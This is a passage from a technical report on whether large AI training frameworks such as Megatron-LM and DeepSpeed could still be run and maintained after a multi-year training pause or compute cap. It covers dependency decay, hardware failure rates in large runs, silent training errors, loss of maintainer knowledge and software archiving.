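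A training framework is also harder to rebuild than an R script. The median R script had 160 lines, the average one used 4.3 libraries, and R scripts rarely depend on a particular chip. A training framework needs compiled extensions, a matching toolkit and driver, and a network that connects many servers. A training team needs more than code that runs without error. Of the 40 packages that Muttakin and colleagues got to run, only 14 reproduced the published results.

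The rates after repair are probably the more useful comparison, because a serious team would repair what it could. With the complete source and the original versions of its dependencies, a few skilled engineers could probably get a release running within days or weeks on the chips it was written for. Rebuilding it for a later chip is less certain to work, because perhaps nobody has compiled that source with a toolkit that supports the chip.

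### A simple model of decay

If a framework has *n* unpinned dependencies, and each has the same independent chance *p* of a breaking change in any year, the chance that nothing has broken after *t* years is

P = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If a release has 30 dependencies and each has a 5% chance of breaking per year, the chance that none has broken after three years is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The expected number of breaks over that time is 30 × 0.05 × 3 = 4.5. The chance of no break falls below one half after about five and a half months. The 30 dependencies and the 5% rate are invented, but they fit a first-hand account. *Code that Doesn't Rot* describes code in a deep-learning laboratory that failed within six months of publication because its dependencies had changed.

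Dependencies often break together, as cuDNN and PyTorch did over Volta, but the model assumes they break independently. Suppose the 30 dependencies form six groups of five, and all five in a group always break at once. The chance of no break after three years is then 0.95¹⁸, or 40%. The expected number of broken packages is still 4.5, but from an average of only 0.9 separate incidents. A shared cause can make several repairs unnecessary, or make one repair much harder because the packages must change together. Muttakin and colleagues spent nearly ten hours on one set of Python packages with circular dependencies.

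The chance that something has broken is also a poor guide to how long the repair will take. If nine breaks in ten take half an hour to fix and the tenth takes two eight-hour days, the average is about two hours. At that average, 4.5 breaks take about nine hours, with the rare difficult breaks accounting for almost 80% of the time. A 99% chance that something has broken is therefore compatible with a repair that takes one or two working days. The time depends mostly on the number of difficult breaks, which in a training framework are likely to involve the toolkit or compiled extensions.

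Drift would slow if the projects beneath the framework also stopped changing. *Code that Doesn't Rot* gives the example of old game consoles such as the Super NES. People still write programs for these consoles, and platform updates can't break those programs because the consoles never change. The table shows how the three-year result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected number of separate breaks | Chance of no break |
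|---|---|---|
| All 30 dependencies keep changing independently | 4.5 | 1% |
| 10 of the 30 stop changing | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20 of the 30 stop changing | 1.5 | 21% |
| All 30 change, in six groups that break together | 0.9 | 40% |
| All 30 pinned, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of disappearing from its server | 0.45 | 64% |

The last row shows why pinning alone isn't enough if the only copies are on other people's servers. Pinning also works only if the old versions still run on the available chip and driver.

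During a training pause, most of the layers beneath the framework would still have maintainers, so the second row may be more accurate than the third.

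## Faults that appear only in large runs, and errors that raise no alarm

A rebuilt release that trains a small model correctly on one eight-GPU server can still fail on 10,000 GPUs. Hardware faults would stop the small test about once a year, but they stop the large run every few hours, and parts of the software get slower as the number of GPUs grows. Other faults let the run finish normally but leave the model worse than it should be.

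### How often large runs stop

In most large runs, the GPUs exchange results at every step and wait for one another, so one broken GPU stops the whole job. The operators then replace the faulty server and restart from the last checkpoint.

The best-known failure counts come from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). While training the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, Meta's engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Their list of causes attributes 268 of these to GPUs. The job used 16,384 × 54/365 = 2,424 GPU-years, so the yearly rates per GPU are

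all causes: 419/2,424 = 17%

GPU faults: 268/2,424 = 11%

A newer Meta job had a lower failure rate. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5% per GPU per year. Faults in GPU memory, processors and cooling contacts caused 214 of the 678 interruptions they list, so the rate for GPU faults alone is 3.3%. The true figure could be as high as 6%, because GPUs also caused some of the faults listed under other headings.

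These rates count interruptions, not dead chips. A reboot fixes some faults, and one bad server can stop a job several times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers.

Smaller runs vary much more. The table adds two runs from the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) and one from *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the reported counts.

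| Run | GPUs | Reported failures | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 14–27% |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble almost every week | About 11% |
| OPT-175B | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Over 105% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 17% |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 10.5% |

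*TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta, or about 108% per GPU per year, so the OPT-175B rate isn't unusual. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of their improvement to earlier work on particular GPU faults and to removing faulty GPUs quickly. A team restarting after a pause would not have done this work on its new cluster, so its early runs might fail about as often as OPT-175B did.

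### What gets harder with scale

Recovery takes longer in bigger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening all the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's modified version of NCCL. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, so a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Extrapolating from the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job would have given one failure every 50 minutes, so even the failure rate of a large job can be hard to predict from a smaller one.

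Meta solved this by dividing the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When one group fails, the others stop for about three minutes in total and train without it for the remaining seven minutes of its repair. Effective training time is then (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%. A frozen release that supports only full restarts would stay near 44%.

Sometimes a GPU fails without producing an error message at first. The other GPUs wait for its data, and the job hangs until a time limit in the communication library expires. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as 30 or 60 minutes. Hangs made up 5,506 of about 55,000 incidents on ByteDance's platform in three months, and one took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also lists such timeouts as an example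 of its most common kind of interruption. On eight GPUs, an engineer can read every log. For larger jobs, Meta wrote a program that works out which GPUs are waiting for which others. In jobs with hundreds of GPUs, it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused on purpose.

A slow machine delays the others just as a broken one does, and Meta's engineers found that one slow machine could hold back thousands of GPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that each server runs slowly 0.1% of the time. A test on one server would run at full speed 99.9% of the time, but in a job with 1,250 servers (10,000 GPUs), the chance that at least one is slow at any moment would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰ = 71%. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion.

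Checkpoints put a sudden load on storage because many GPUs save their shards at about the same time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs where saving used only 16% of the storage system's rated write bandwidth on average, while requests queued up. At that rate, a save takes about six times as long as it would at the full rated bandwidth. Loading a checkpoint after a restart used 21.5% of the read bandwidth. A test on one server would be unlikely to reveal this slowdown, since it sends far fewer requests at once.

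Network settings are another problem, because engineers tune them for a particular cluster. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers changed how NCCL divides data into chunks to suit the delays in their network, and gave small control messages priority. In Meta's later cluster, a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, so the engineers kept most communication inside a building. A frozen copy of Megatron-LM would not contain such settings, and a team on a new network would have to find its own.

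At about 1,000 GPUs, people can manage most of these problems by hand. The K2 team kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each hardware failure and relaunched the job. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a 1,000-GPU run would stop about every 51 hours. If each interruption took up two and a quarter hours, including the work lost since the last checkpoint, that run would lose 4% of its time and a run on 16,384 GPUs would lose 73%. Meta's engineers kept the loss below 10% because their automation handled nearly all the failures, and only three needed significant manual work. A team that revived a framework for a run of that size would also need software to detect faults and restart the job.

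### Wrong results without a crash

The loss falls in many faulty runs, so engineers can miss a fault when they judge a run by its loss, as they usually do. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BLOOM, where copies of the weights that should have been identical drifted apart on different GPUs while the loss looked healthy. The BLOOM team took 10 days to notice the problem and another 4 to diagnose and fix it.

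A library update could cause a silent error by changing a default, because an old script that doesn't specify a setting uses whatever value the installed version supplies. *ATTUNE* (2026) reports that when the learning rate was deliberately multiplied by ten, the first-step loss differed by 0.02%. When gradients were deliberately added up in BF16, it differed by 0.04%. Runs without any fault differed by up to 1.98%, so comparing first-step losses would miss both changes. A wrong learning rate can't affect the first loss, because the program computes that loss before it updates the model.

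The order of addition also affects the result, because computers round after each sum. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Changing the number of GPUs or the version of the communication library can change the order in which the GPUs add gradients. The differences are usually harmless, but they make it harder to tell a small bug from rounding. To limit rounding errors, Meta's engineers added Llama 3's gradients in 32-bit precision.

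Random numbers set a new model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. A seed, the number that starts the random sequence, gives the same results only if the software generates the numbers and uses them in the same way. A new library version or a different parallel layout can change either. The new sequence may be just as good, but the team can no longer compare the run exactly with an old log. If GPUs that should start with identical copies of a layer draw different numbers, the run itself is wrong.

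Faulty gradient synchronisation can do much more damage. When a batch is too large for memory, a framework splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that in some configurations that kept the optimizer in CPU memory, DeepSpeed used only the first micro-batch's gradients. The bug had been in the code for about a year and a half, since September 2024. Fixing it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average test score from 48.3 to 53.4. Several published papers had compared new training methods with models weakened by this bug, and once the software worked properly, the ordinary method beat the new ones on mathematics. A team that had frozen DeepSpeed during those months would have kept the bug.

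Limozin and colleagues also found a bug in OpenRLHF, a program built on DeepSpeed, that came from reusing old code for a new purpose. OpenRLHF averaged the losses of separate batches without weighting them by length. If one batch has 100 tokens and a loss of 2, and another has 300 tokens and a loss of 1, this gives 1.5 instead of the correct 1.25. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, batches usually have equal numbers of tokens, so the unweighted average is correct. In later stages their lengths vary, and the same code gives wrong results.

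A checkpoint can also load incorrectly without raising an error. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the software swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of a model's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes didn't change. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as usual. In another model, the optimizer lost its step count after a restart. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

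Hardware can also return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that, in ByteDance's experience, these faults often develop as GPUs age, and faulty GPUs can pass general stress tests. If an agreement kept today's chips in use for many years, silent corruption might become more common.

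### Finding silent errors

At Amazon, Wen and colleagues tested three training frameworks with five recently released models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Dependencies caused 27 of the 61 problems, most often Megatron-LM or the code that adapts it to new models. Checks on complete training runs missed at least 16 of the silent problems. Comparing individual parts with a trusted reference worked much better and was the first method to detect 29 of the 32. The models had unusual new components, so these numbers probably overstate the risk for a well-tested older model.

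Distributed code has bugs that a program on one GPU can't have. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu and Niu, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in three frameworks, including DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, and identifies causes such as faulty communication between GPUs. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find bugs that produce wrong results without an error message. The method runs the same training step on several GPUs and on one GPU, then compares the intermediate results. To estimate normal rounding errors, it repeats the single-GPU step with tiny random changes to the input. In the cases plotted in the paper, bugs caused errors about 100 times larger than rounding did.

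One program for detecting silent bugs found all 11 known ones that its developers reproduced in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for low-precision training, plus three new ones. This required only one machine with eight GPUs. One mistake in tensor parallelism took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to change the loss by 3%. The program found it in 54 seconds.

TrainCheck, the program described in *Training with Confidence*, learns rules from programs that work correctly and then looks for violations during a run. One such rule is which values should stay equal on different GPUs. It doesn't need a second version of the model for comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 known errors, and according to the paper's abstract, it also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

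Most of these methods need little hardware, which is encouraging for a team reviving an old release. But the checking programs also depend on PyTorch and could stop working for the same reasons as the framework. A comparison would also miss a fault in code that both versions share, which is another reason to keep logs from the original release.

### What a training cap leaves testable

In the earlier example, about 1,000 H100s took 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each GPU, the cap allows about 29,000 GPU-days of training. A team could divide this between more GPUs and less time in any way it liked:

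| GPUs | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 4,000 | 7 days |
| 16,384 | 42 hours |
| 98,304 | 7 hours |

The run takes 79 GPU-years, so if the failure rate per GPU stays the same, every row has the same expected number of interruptions. That number is 8 to 14 at Meta's two rates and more than 80 at OPT-175B's. Capped training would keep basic restart procedures in use, but no single run would test them as thoroughly as Llama 3's 419 interruptions did.

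Most teams would probably use between 1,000 and 4,000 GPUs, because that many can finish the largest legal run within a month. Taking 16,000 GPUs away from paying customers would finish the run sooner but wouldn't reduce the computation it needs. The largest layouts would therefore go untried for years unless somebody tested them deliberately.

A deliberate test could be quite short. Llama 3's largest batches contained 16 million tokens, so 100 steps of a new 405-billion-parameter model would take

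6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶ × 100 = 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval. On 16,384 H100s, the calculation itself would last about 10 minutes. That is long enough to test start-up, saving a checkpoint, and communication between all the GPUs. The operators could also switch off a server to test recovery.

At 98,304 GPUs, each step in Meta's test used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A test of that size could run 11 steps before reaching the approval threshold and about 1,100 before reaching the cap. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and a failure every 18 minutes, the longer test would include 11 saves and about 20 failures, but it would be too short to show the 3% change in loss that took 4,000 steps to appear. Governments might also object that such tests prepare a cluster for a run the agreement prohibits.

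### Simulations and inference clusters

Some faults in large jobs can be reproduced in small ones. When a run on eight servers ran out of memory and stopped, Wen and colleagues got the same error on one server in about three minutes. They found that the length of the training texts caused it, not the number of GPUs. However, their largest tests used only 16 servers, so they are weak evidence about jobs on 10,000 GPUs. Wan and colleagues report that small-scale tests miss some errors in ByteDance's training code.

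Simulation can reveal some of the faults that smaller tests miss. Meta's engineers wrote a program that imitates a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors by skipping most of the calculations but keeping the surrounding logic. It showed that the GPU groups would take nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and later measured the same delay on the real cluster. But the simulation can't find faults in GPU code. The full-size test also revealed two delays of 45 seconds each, one caused by a bug and the other by a system that smooths out sudden changes in power use.

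Large inference clusters would be a weaker substitute. An operator normally runs many separate copies of a model, each on one server or a small group of servers. A failure in one copy therefore doesn't stop the others, and thousands of GPUs never have to work in step or save a shared checkpoint. But if the connections between the groups were fast enough, the operator could take the cluster out of service for an hour or two and run a short training test on all of it.

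## What is lost when the maintainers leave

Fixing a fault in a large run often means changing the framework's code. After a long pause, a team might have to do this without the people who wrote it. The difficulty would depend on how much of the maintainers' knowledge survives in writing and how many of them the team could still find.

### What the code doesn't contain

In the issue thread GitHub's *[BUG]: Running ColossalAI in H800 with torch 2.0*, a user tries to run the automatic-parallelism example from the training framework Colossal-AI on NVIDIA H800s. The user believes that these GPUs need CUDA 12 and therefore PyTorch 2.0 or newer, but the example relies on PyTorch 1.12. The user replaces a missing function with one that has a similar name, and the program fails again. A developer then explains that the team never adapted automatic parallelism to newer versions because it performed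 worse than other methods and few people used it. Later replies cover which examples should work on PyTorch 2.0 and which setting turns off the optimizations that need Apex. A developer also explains that a "no kernel" error on a V100 occurs because FlashAttention doesn't support that GPU, not because of a bug in Colossal-AI.

Someone with only the code could spend days repairing the automatic-parallelism example without learning that its developers had given up on it. The issue thread would help if somebody had saved it, but cloning a repository with Git copies only the code and its history, not the issue threads. Old threads cover only the questions people asked at the time. The last comment in this one reports an NCCL error on a cluster that combines H800s and V100s, and gives no solution.

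Commit histories often don't explain changes either. Gao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, used the metadata of 5.7 million releases on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, to find every package that required TensorFlow or PyTorch, directly or through other packages. By November 2021, newer versions of 364 packages no longer required TensorFlow, and newer versions of 201 no longer required PyTorch. Gao and colleagues found repositories for 425 of these packages and searched their commit messages, issues, release notes and pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review). They found a reason for dropping the framework in only 127 cases, or 30%. Dropping a framework is a large and deliberate step, so developers probably explain small workarounds even less often.

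Much of the discussion about Megatron-LM may exist only inside NVIDIA. RepositoryStats' *NVIDIA / Megatron-LM* listed 5,319 commits when the project was five years old, but only 52 merged pull requests. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / Megatron-LM issue stats* listed only 17 merged pull requests out of 265. The counts disagree, but both suggest that NVIDIA's engineers reviewed most changes privately before publishing them. DeepSpeed's developers worked more openly. In about the same period, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / deepspeedai / DeepSpeed issue stats* counted 181 pull requests from 56 people in one year, and the maintainers merged 122 of them. Public records should be better for Megatron-LM code written since NVIDIA opened up its development in December 2025.

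Design papers preserve some of what the maintainers knew. They explain the parallelism methods and report speeds, but mostly for configurations that worked. A team with different hardware would also want to know which configurations had failed and which nobody had tried.

### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that no amount of writing can close such gaps. He considered the main product of programming to be the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their "theory" of it. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer new questions about it.

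Naur thought this understanding goes beyond any documentation in three ways. The programmers can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and they can justify why each part is the way it is. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs. Naur believed no set of rules could capture this last ability, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

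His main evidence is the history of a compiler. One group of programmers had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design, and could ask the original programmers for advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Later programmers took over the extended compiler without the original programmers' help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the later additions had made that structure useless.

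Naur also describes a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on their knowledge of the system and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation but regularly ran into problems because they misunderstood it, and the experienced programmers could easily resolve these problems.

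In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may still run and give useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody wants a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called the team's understanding a theory, and considered it "strictly impossible" to recover from documents alone. New programmers could build another theory around the old code, but this would be slow and frustrating, and their theory might not match the code. He recommended writing a new program instead, which he thought would cost no more and possibly less.

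The computer scientist Donald Knuth disagreed, and Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes his view that better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. Draft notes by Invent with Python (2025) similarly blame organisations that neglect documentation once the software works. Miller defends Naur with Ryle's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle, so a document containing every fact about a program would not give its reader the skill to change it.

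Miller's argument shows that reading isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a new team needs the old one. People can learn to juggle by practising, and engineers can practise on a frozen release by running it, changing it and seeing what breaks. The compiler case is better evidence against Knuth, because the second group overlooked facilities that the documents described. But it is a single case, and Naur reports damage to the compiler's structure, not that the compiler stopped working.

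This matters less for a team that wants to finish one large run than for one that will maintain the code for ten years. Training code is also easier to check than many programs, because engineers can test a change against the same training step on one GPU, although this won't show how it behaves on thousands. Naur's argument is therefore most worrying when a team has to make large changes, such as moving the release to new chips. A team using H100s and the original software might need to change very little.

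### How many people hold the knowledge

If many people understand a framework, a new team has a better chance of finding someone to ask. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on public repositories, publishes a distribution score for each project:

score = 1 − (commits by the most active person / all commits)

DeepSpeed's score was 0.859 in May 2026, which means its most active contributor had made 14% of the commits. Megatron-LM's score was 0.871 in a May 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / Megatron-LM*. The table compares the two with Alpa, a training framework its developers have since abandoned, and with the repository in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigscience-workshop/bigscience committers*. That repository contains the scripts, logs and documentation of BigScience, the research project that trained BLOOM.

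| Repository | People with commits | Most active person's share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed, May 2026 | 457 | 14% |
| Megatron-LM, May 2024 | 100 | 13% |
| Alpa | 52 | 45% |
| BigScience's scripts and logs | 15 | 62% |

Megatron-LM has grown since then. beam's *NVIDIA/Megatron-LM* listed 330 contributors in May 2026.

These figures probably make knowledge look more widespread than it is. DeepSpeed's 457 contributors averaged fewer than seven commits each, and many have presumably moved on. Navigara's analysis credits Masahiro Tanaka alone with 33% of commits, perhaps because it covers a more recent period. Two of Alpa's main contributors appear twice in the list under different email addresses. Once their entries are combined, four people account for 569 of 666 commits, or 85%.

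Torchtitan's developers also work on PyTorch. If they stopped maintaining torchtitan but stayed on PyTorch, a new team could still ask them about most of the underlying code.

Researchers often use a different measure, the truck factor, which is the smallest number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck, hence the name) before a project was in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou et al., 2019) estimated it by identifying the main authors of each file and finding the smallest group that covered at least half of the files. Of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% had a truck factor of one, 25% had a truck factor of two, and fewer than 6% had one above five.

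### How often projects recover

Avelino and colleagues then looked for projects that had lost this whole core group and for new core developers who later took over. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on a much larger sample that included less popular projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
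| Of these, found new core developers | 41% | 27% |
| Projects that recovered were usually | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

The samples explain some of the difference in losses, but the definitions of a lost developer probably matter too. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one, so their data would show no loss if everyone stopped at the same time. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted anyone with no commits for a year, which is closer to what would happen in a pause. Because the two studies found opposite results on age, neither is a good basis for predicting whether an old framework would recover better than a new one.

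In Avelino and colleagues' sample, 86% of the projects that recovered did so through a single new core developer. About half of the recovered projects relied entirely on people who had contributed before the maintainers left. Recovery also became less likely with time, since 64% of recoveries came in the first year, 23% in the second and 12% after that.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the new core developers and received 33 answers. The most common motive, at 53%, was their own use of the software. Only 13% said they were paid. During a pause that stopped all large training, a framework would have few users with this motive. A five-year pause would also outlast the period in which most projects recovered. Volunteers would therefore be less likely to rescue a framework than these rates suggest.

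A company or government preparing to restart training could pay people to do it. Two survey respondents thought company support made losing core developers much less of a concern, but it doesn't guarantee that the same people stay. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 projects in which those owned by organisations had high turnover among core developers.

### How long scientific software lasts

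*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) examines how long developers keep working on a project. The researchers started with 131 million public projects and kept those with more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify the README files, which left 18,247 scientific projects. They counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of their data, which ends in 2023. About 64% met this definition.

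Over a 15-year window, the average project lasted 6.44 years. Code for a single publication lasted 3.94 years, tools for one field 6.52, and scientific infrastructure 7.44. Among fields, computer science had the shortest average, at 5.74 years.

The researchers also estimated how different factors affected the risk of abandonment at any given time. After they adjusted for size, starting year and other characteristics, infrastructure had a 45% lower risk than code for a single publication. Projects also lasted longer if they had more core authors or if more projects depended on them. Core authors with government email addresses were associated with a 14% lower risk, and those with university addresses with an 8% higher risk. The scientific projects had an 8% lower risk than a matched sample of 36,494 other projects.

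These lifetimes are probably overestimates, because the researchers excluded projects whose last commit came before November 2018. A project begun in 2005 could enter the sample only if its developers were still working on it 13 years later. The exclusion might also partly explain why recently started projects had a much higher risk of abandonment, which surprised the researchers.

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed have large teams and many dependent projects, so in normal times they should outlast the average. A pause would remove much of this advantage, because dependent projects help keep a framework alive only if people still use them. The study also measures when developers stop, not when the code stops working, so an average lifetime above six years doesn't mean a frozen release would run for that long.

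### Training frameworks that developers have already abandoned

Alpa converted single-device training code to run on a cluster and automatically chose the combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Its developers last updated the repository in December 2023 and have since archived it as read-only. In a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, they describe Alpa as a research artifact that they no longer actively maintain, and direct readers to XLA, Google's compiler, which now contains Alpa's core algorithm and still has maintainers. In October 2026, Alpa's package page still listed version 0.2.3 as the latest release.

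Alpa's algorithm survived, but the original program would need a lot of repair before anyone could run it. Its communication code requires a package built for CUDA 11.1, a toolkit older than the H100. Its example for training a small image classifier pins JAX, the numerical library beneath Alpa, to version 0.2.21. The developers also released their own version of JAX's compiled component, which a new team might have to maintain too. Few people seem to need the program. Ecosyste.ms counted 214 downloads in a month, and some of those were probably automated copying.

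Colossal-AI's automatic parallelism is a smaller case of the same thing, because its developers stopped updating that feature but kept maintaining the rest of the framework. Parts of a framework with many options may therefore already be dead in Naur's sense when a pause begins.

Copies of a framework that researchers adapted for one project also lose their maintainers. BigCode, an open project that trains models to write code, has its own version of Megatron-LM. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project / Megatron-LM issue stats* lists 26 merged pull requests, but no new issues or pull requests in the year to September 2025. BigScience's repository had no commits in the year before Ecosyste.ms counted them. This fits Hinsen's view that code for a single project is the most vulnerable layer. The neglect is a problem for anyone planning a restart, because these repositories contain the settings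 and records of completed runs.

Gao and colleagues give Microsoft's CNTK and the Japanese framework Chainer as examples of older frameworks whose development stopped because they could not compete. Their users could move to TensorFlow or PyTorch, and engineers who moved kept training models and learning about the new software.

All of these cases are weak evidence about a pause. Alpa's developers could leave because XLA's maintainers would look after the algorithm, and Colossal-AI's could neglect one feature because users had other ways to train. A pause could leave every large training framework idle at once. Nobody would need to rescue any particular one, and engineers would have no active replacement to keep their skills up with.

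### Engineers who stay in practice

Inference work would preserve some of the skills. Engineers who serve large models split matrix multiplications across GPUs, tune attention kernels, diagnose communication faults and update drivers. They could probably help a new team with most problems below the framework, but they would get no practice with the code that only training uses.

Training code may also disappear from projects that serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues found documented reasons for 44 of the packages that had dropped PyTorch. Thirteen dropped it to simplify their functions, 13 to make the installation smaller and 10 because of incompatibilities. The developers of *datasetinsights*, for example, removed all their code for training models to concentrate on loading data and calculating statistics. Others replaced PyTorch or TensorFlow with the smaller ONNX Runtime, which runs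 finished models. During a pause, more developers would have a reason to do this, and fewer people would then know the removed code.

Former maintainers could come back. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which developers who had left had a 35 to 55% chance of returning. Suppose that a framework has 20 parts, that *k* people understand each part, and that each person has an independent chance *q* of being available after the pause. The expected number of parts that nobody available understands is

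gaps = 20 × (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.45, the middle of that range, a framework would have 11 gaps with one expert per part, about 3.3 with three, and about 1 with five. The real chance could be higher, because a government or company could offer good salaries, or lower, because people forget details and may retire. Experts may also be unavailable together, for example if one company employs them all and won't release them. AI agents that can read old code might fill some of the gaps, but they would have to work from the same incomplete records.

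Capped training would preserve much more knowledge. Teams working below the MIRI draft's limit would still use the optimizer, save checkpoints and combine several kinds of parallelism, and new engineers could learn by working with experienced ones. Naur considered this close contact essential for passing on the theory of a program. Experience of very large runs would still fade, because few people have it now and the cap would give them little chance to teach it through practice.

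## Keeping a runnable copy for years

If an old release still runs, a team can use it without changing the code, so the team doesn't need most of the knowledge that left with its maintainers. To keep it running, someone has to store the software it depends on, and perhaps the hardware too. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source archive, such as Software Heritage | Public source code and its history | Compiled packages, the CUDA toolkit, the driver, issue threads |
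| Pinned versions with a private package mirror | The exact packages, usually in compiled form | The operating system and the driver |
| Container image | The framework, its packages and the CUDA libraries | The Linux kernel, the driver and the chip |
| Guix or Nix | Build recipes for every dependency, down to the compiler | Ready-made copies of most NVIDIA software, and usually the host's driver |
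| Complete stored machine | All the software, including the driver, and the chips | Spare parts and security fixes |

### Source archives and package mirrors

Software Heritage, a nonprofit project founded in 2015, tries to archive all public source code. According to Software Heritage's *Software rot* (2025), the archive contained over 400 million projects in December 2025. One of its users was an astrophysicist whose code had disappeared from Bitbucket, a commercial host. The archive stores a project's commits as well as its latest files, so an engineer in 2031 could probably recover the exact source of a 2026 Megatron-LM release.

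The engineer would also need the source code of the framework's dependencies. In *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly such code disappears. They work on Guix, a package manager that can build every program from source. For each of five old Guix releases, they tried to download every package's source code from its original address. The file was missing or altered for 3.6% of packages after one year and 8.5% after five. Of the sources that Guix used in January 2024, the Software Heritage archive had 93.8% and lacked 1.3%. They couldn't determine whether it had the rest.

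Suppose a release needs 100 source packages, and each has an independent 8.5% chance of disappearing from its original address within five years. The chance that all 100 remain there is 0.915¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 7,000. If the archive lacks 1.3% of them, the chance that a package is missing from both places is 0.085 × 0.013 = 0.11%, and the chance of recovering all 100 is 90%. The real chance of recovering them all is probably lower, because an obscure project is more likely to be missing from both. One missing package can also block many others. In Guix, 184 packages depended on a single version of the Java toolkit whose source had vanished.

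A private mirror stores the packages themselves on the team's own server, usually already compiled. Public indexes are a poor substitute. PyPI keeps old packages indefinitely, but Courtès and colleagues note that it has no committed retention policy. PyPI also offers some packages only in compiled form, so a source archive can't replace them. In July 2025, RAPIDS, which publishes GPU libraries for data science, announced that its compiled Python packages were missing from NVIDIA's index. That month it also announced that it was moving older packages on another index to a "legacy" label, where an old installation script might not find them.

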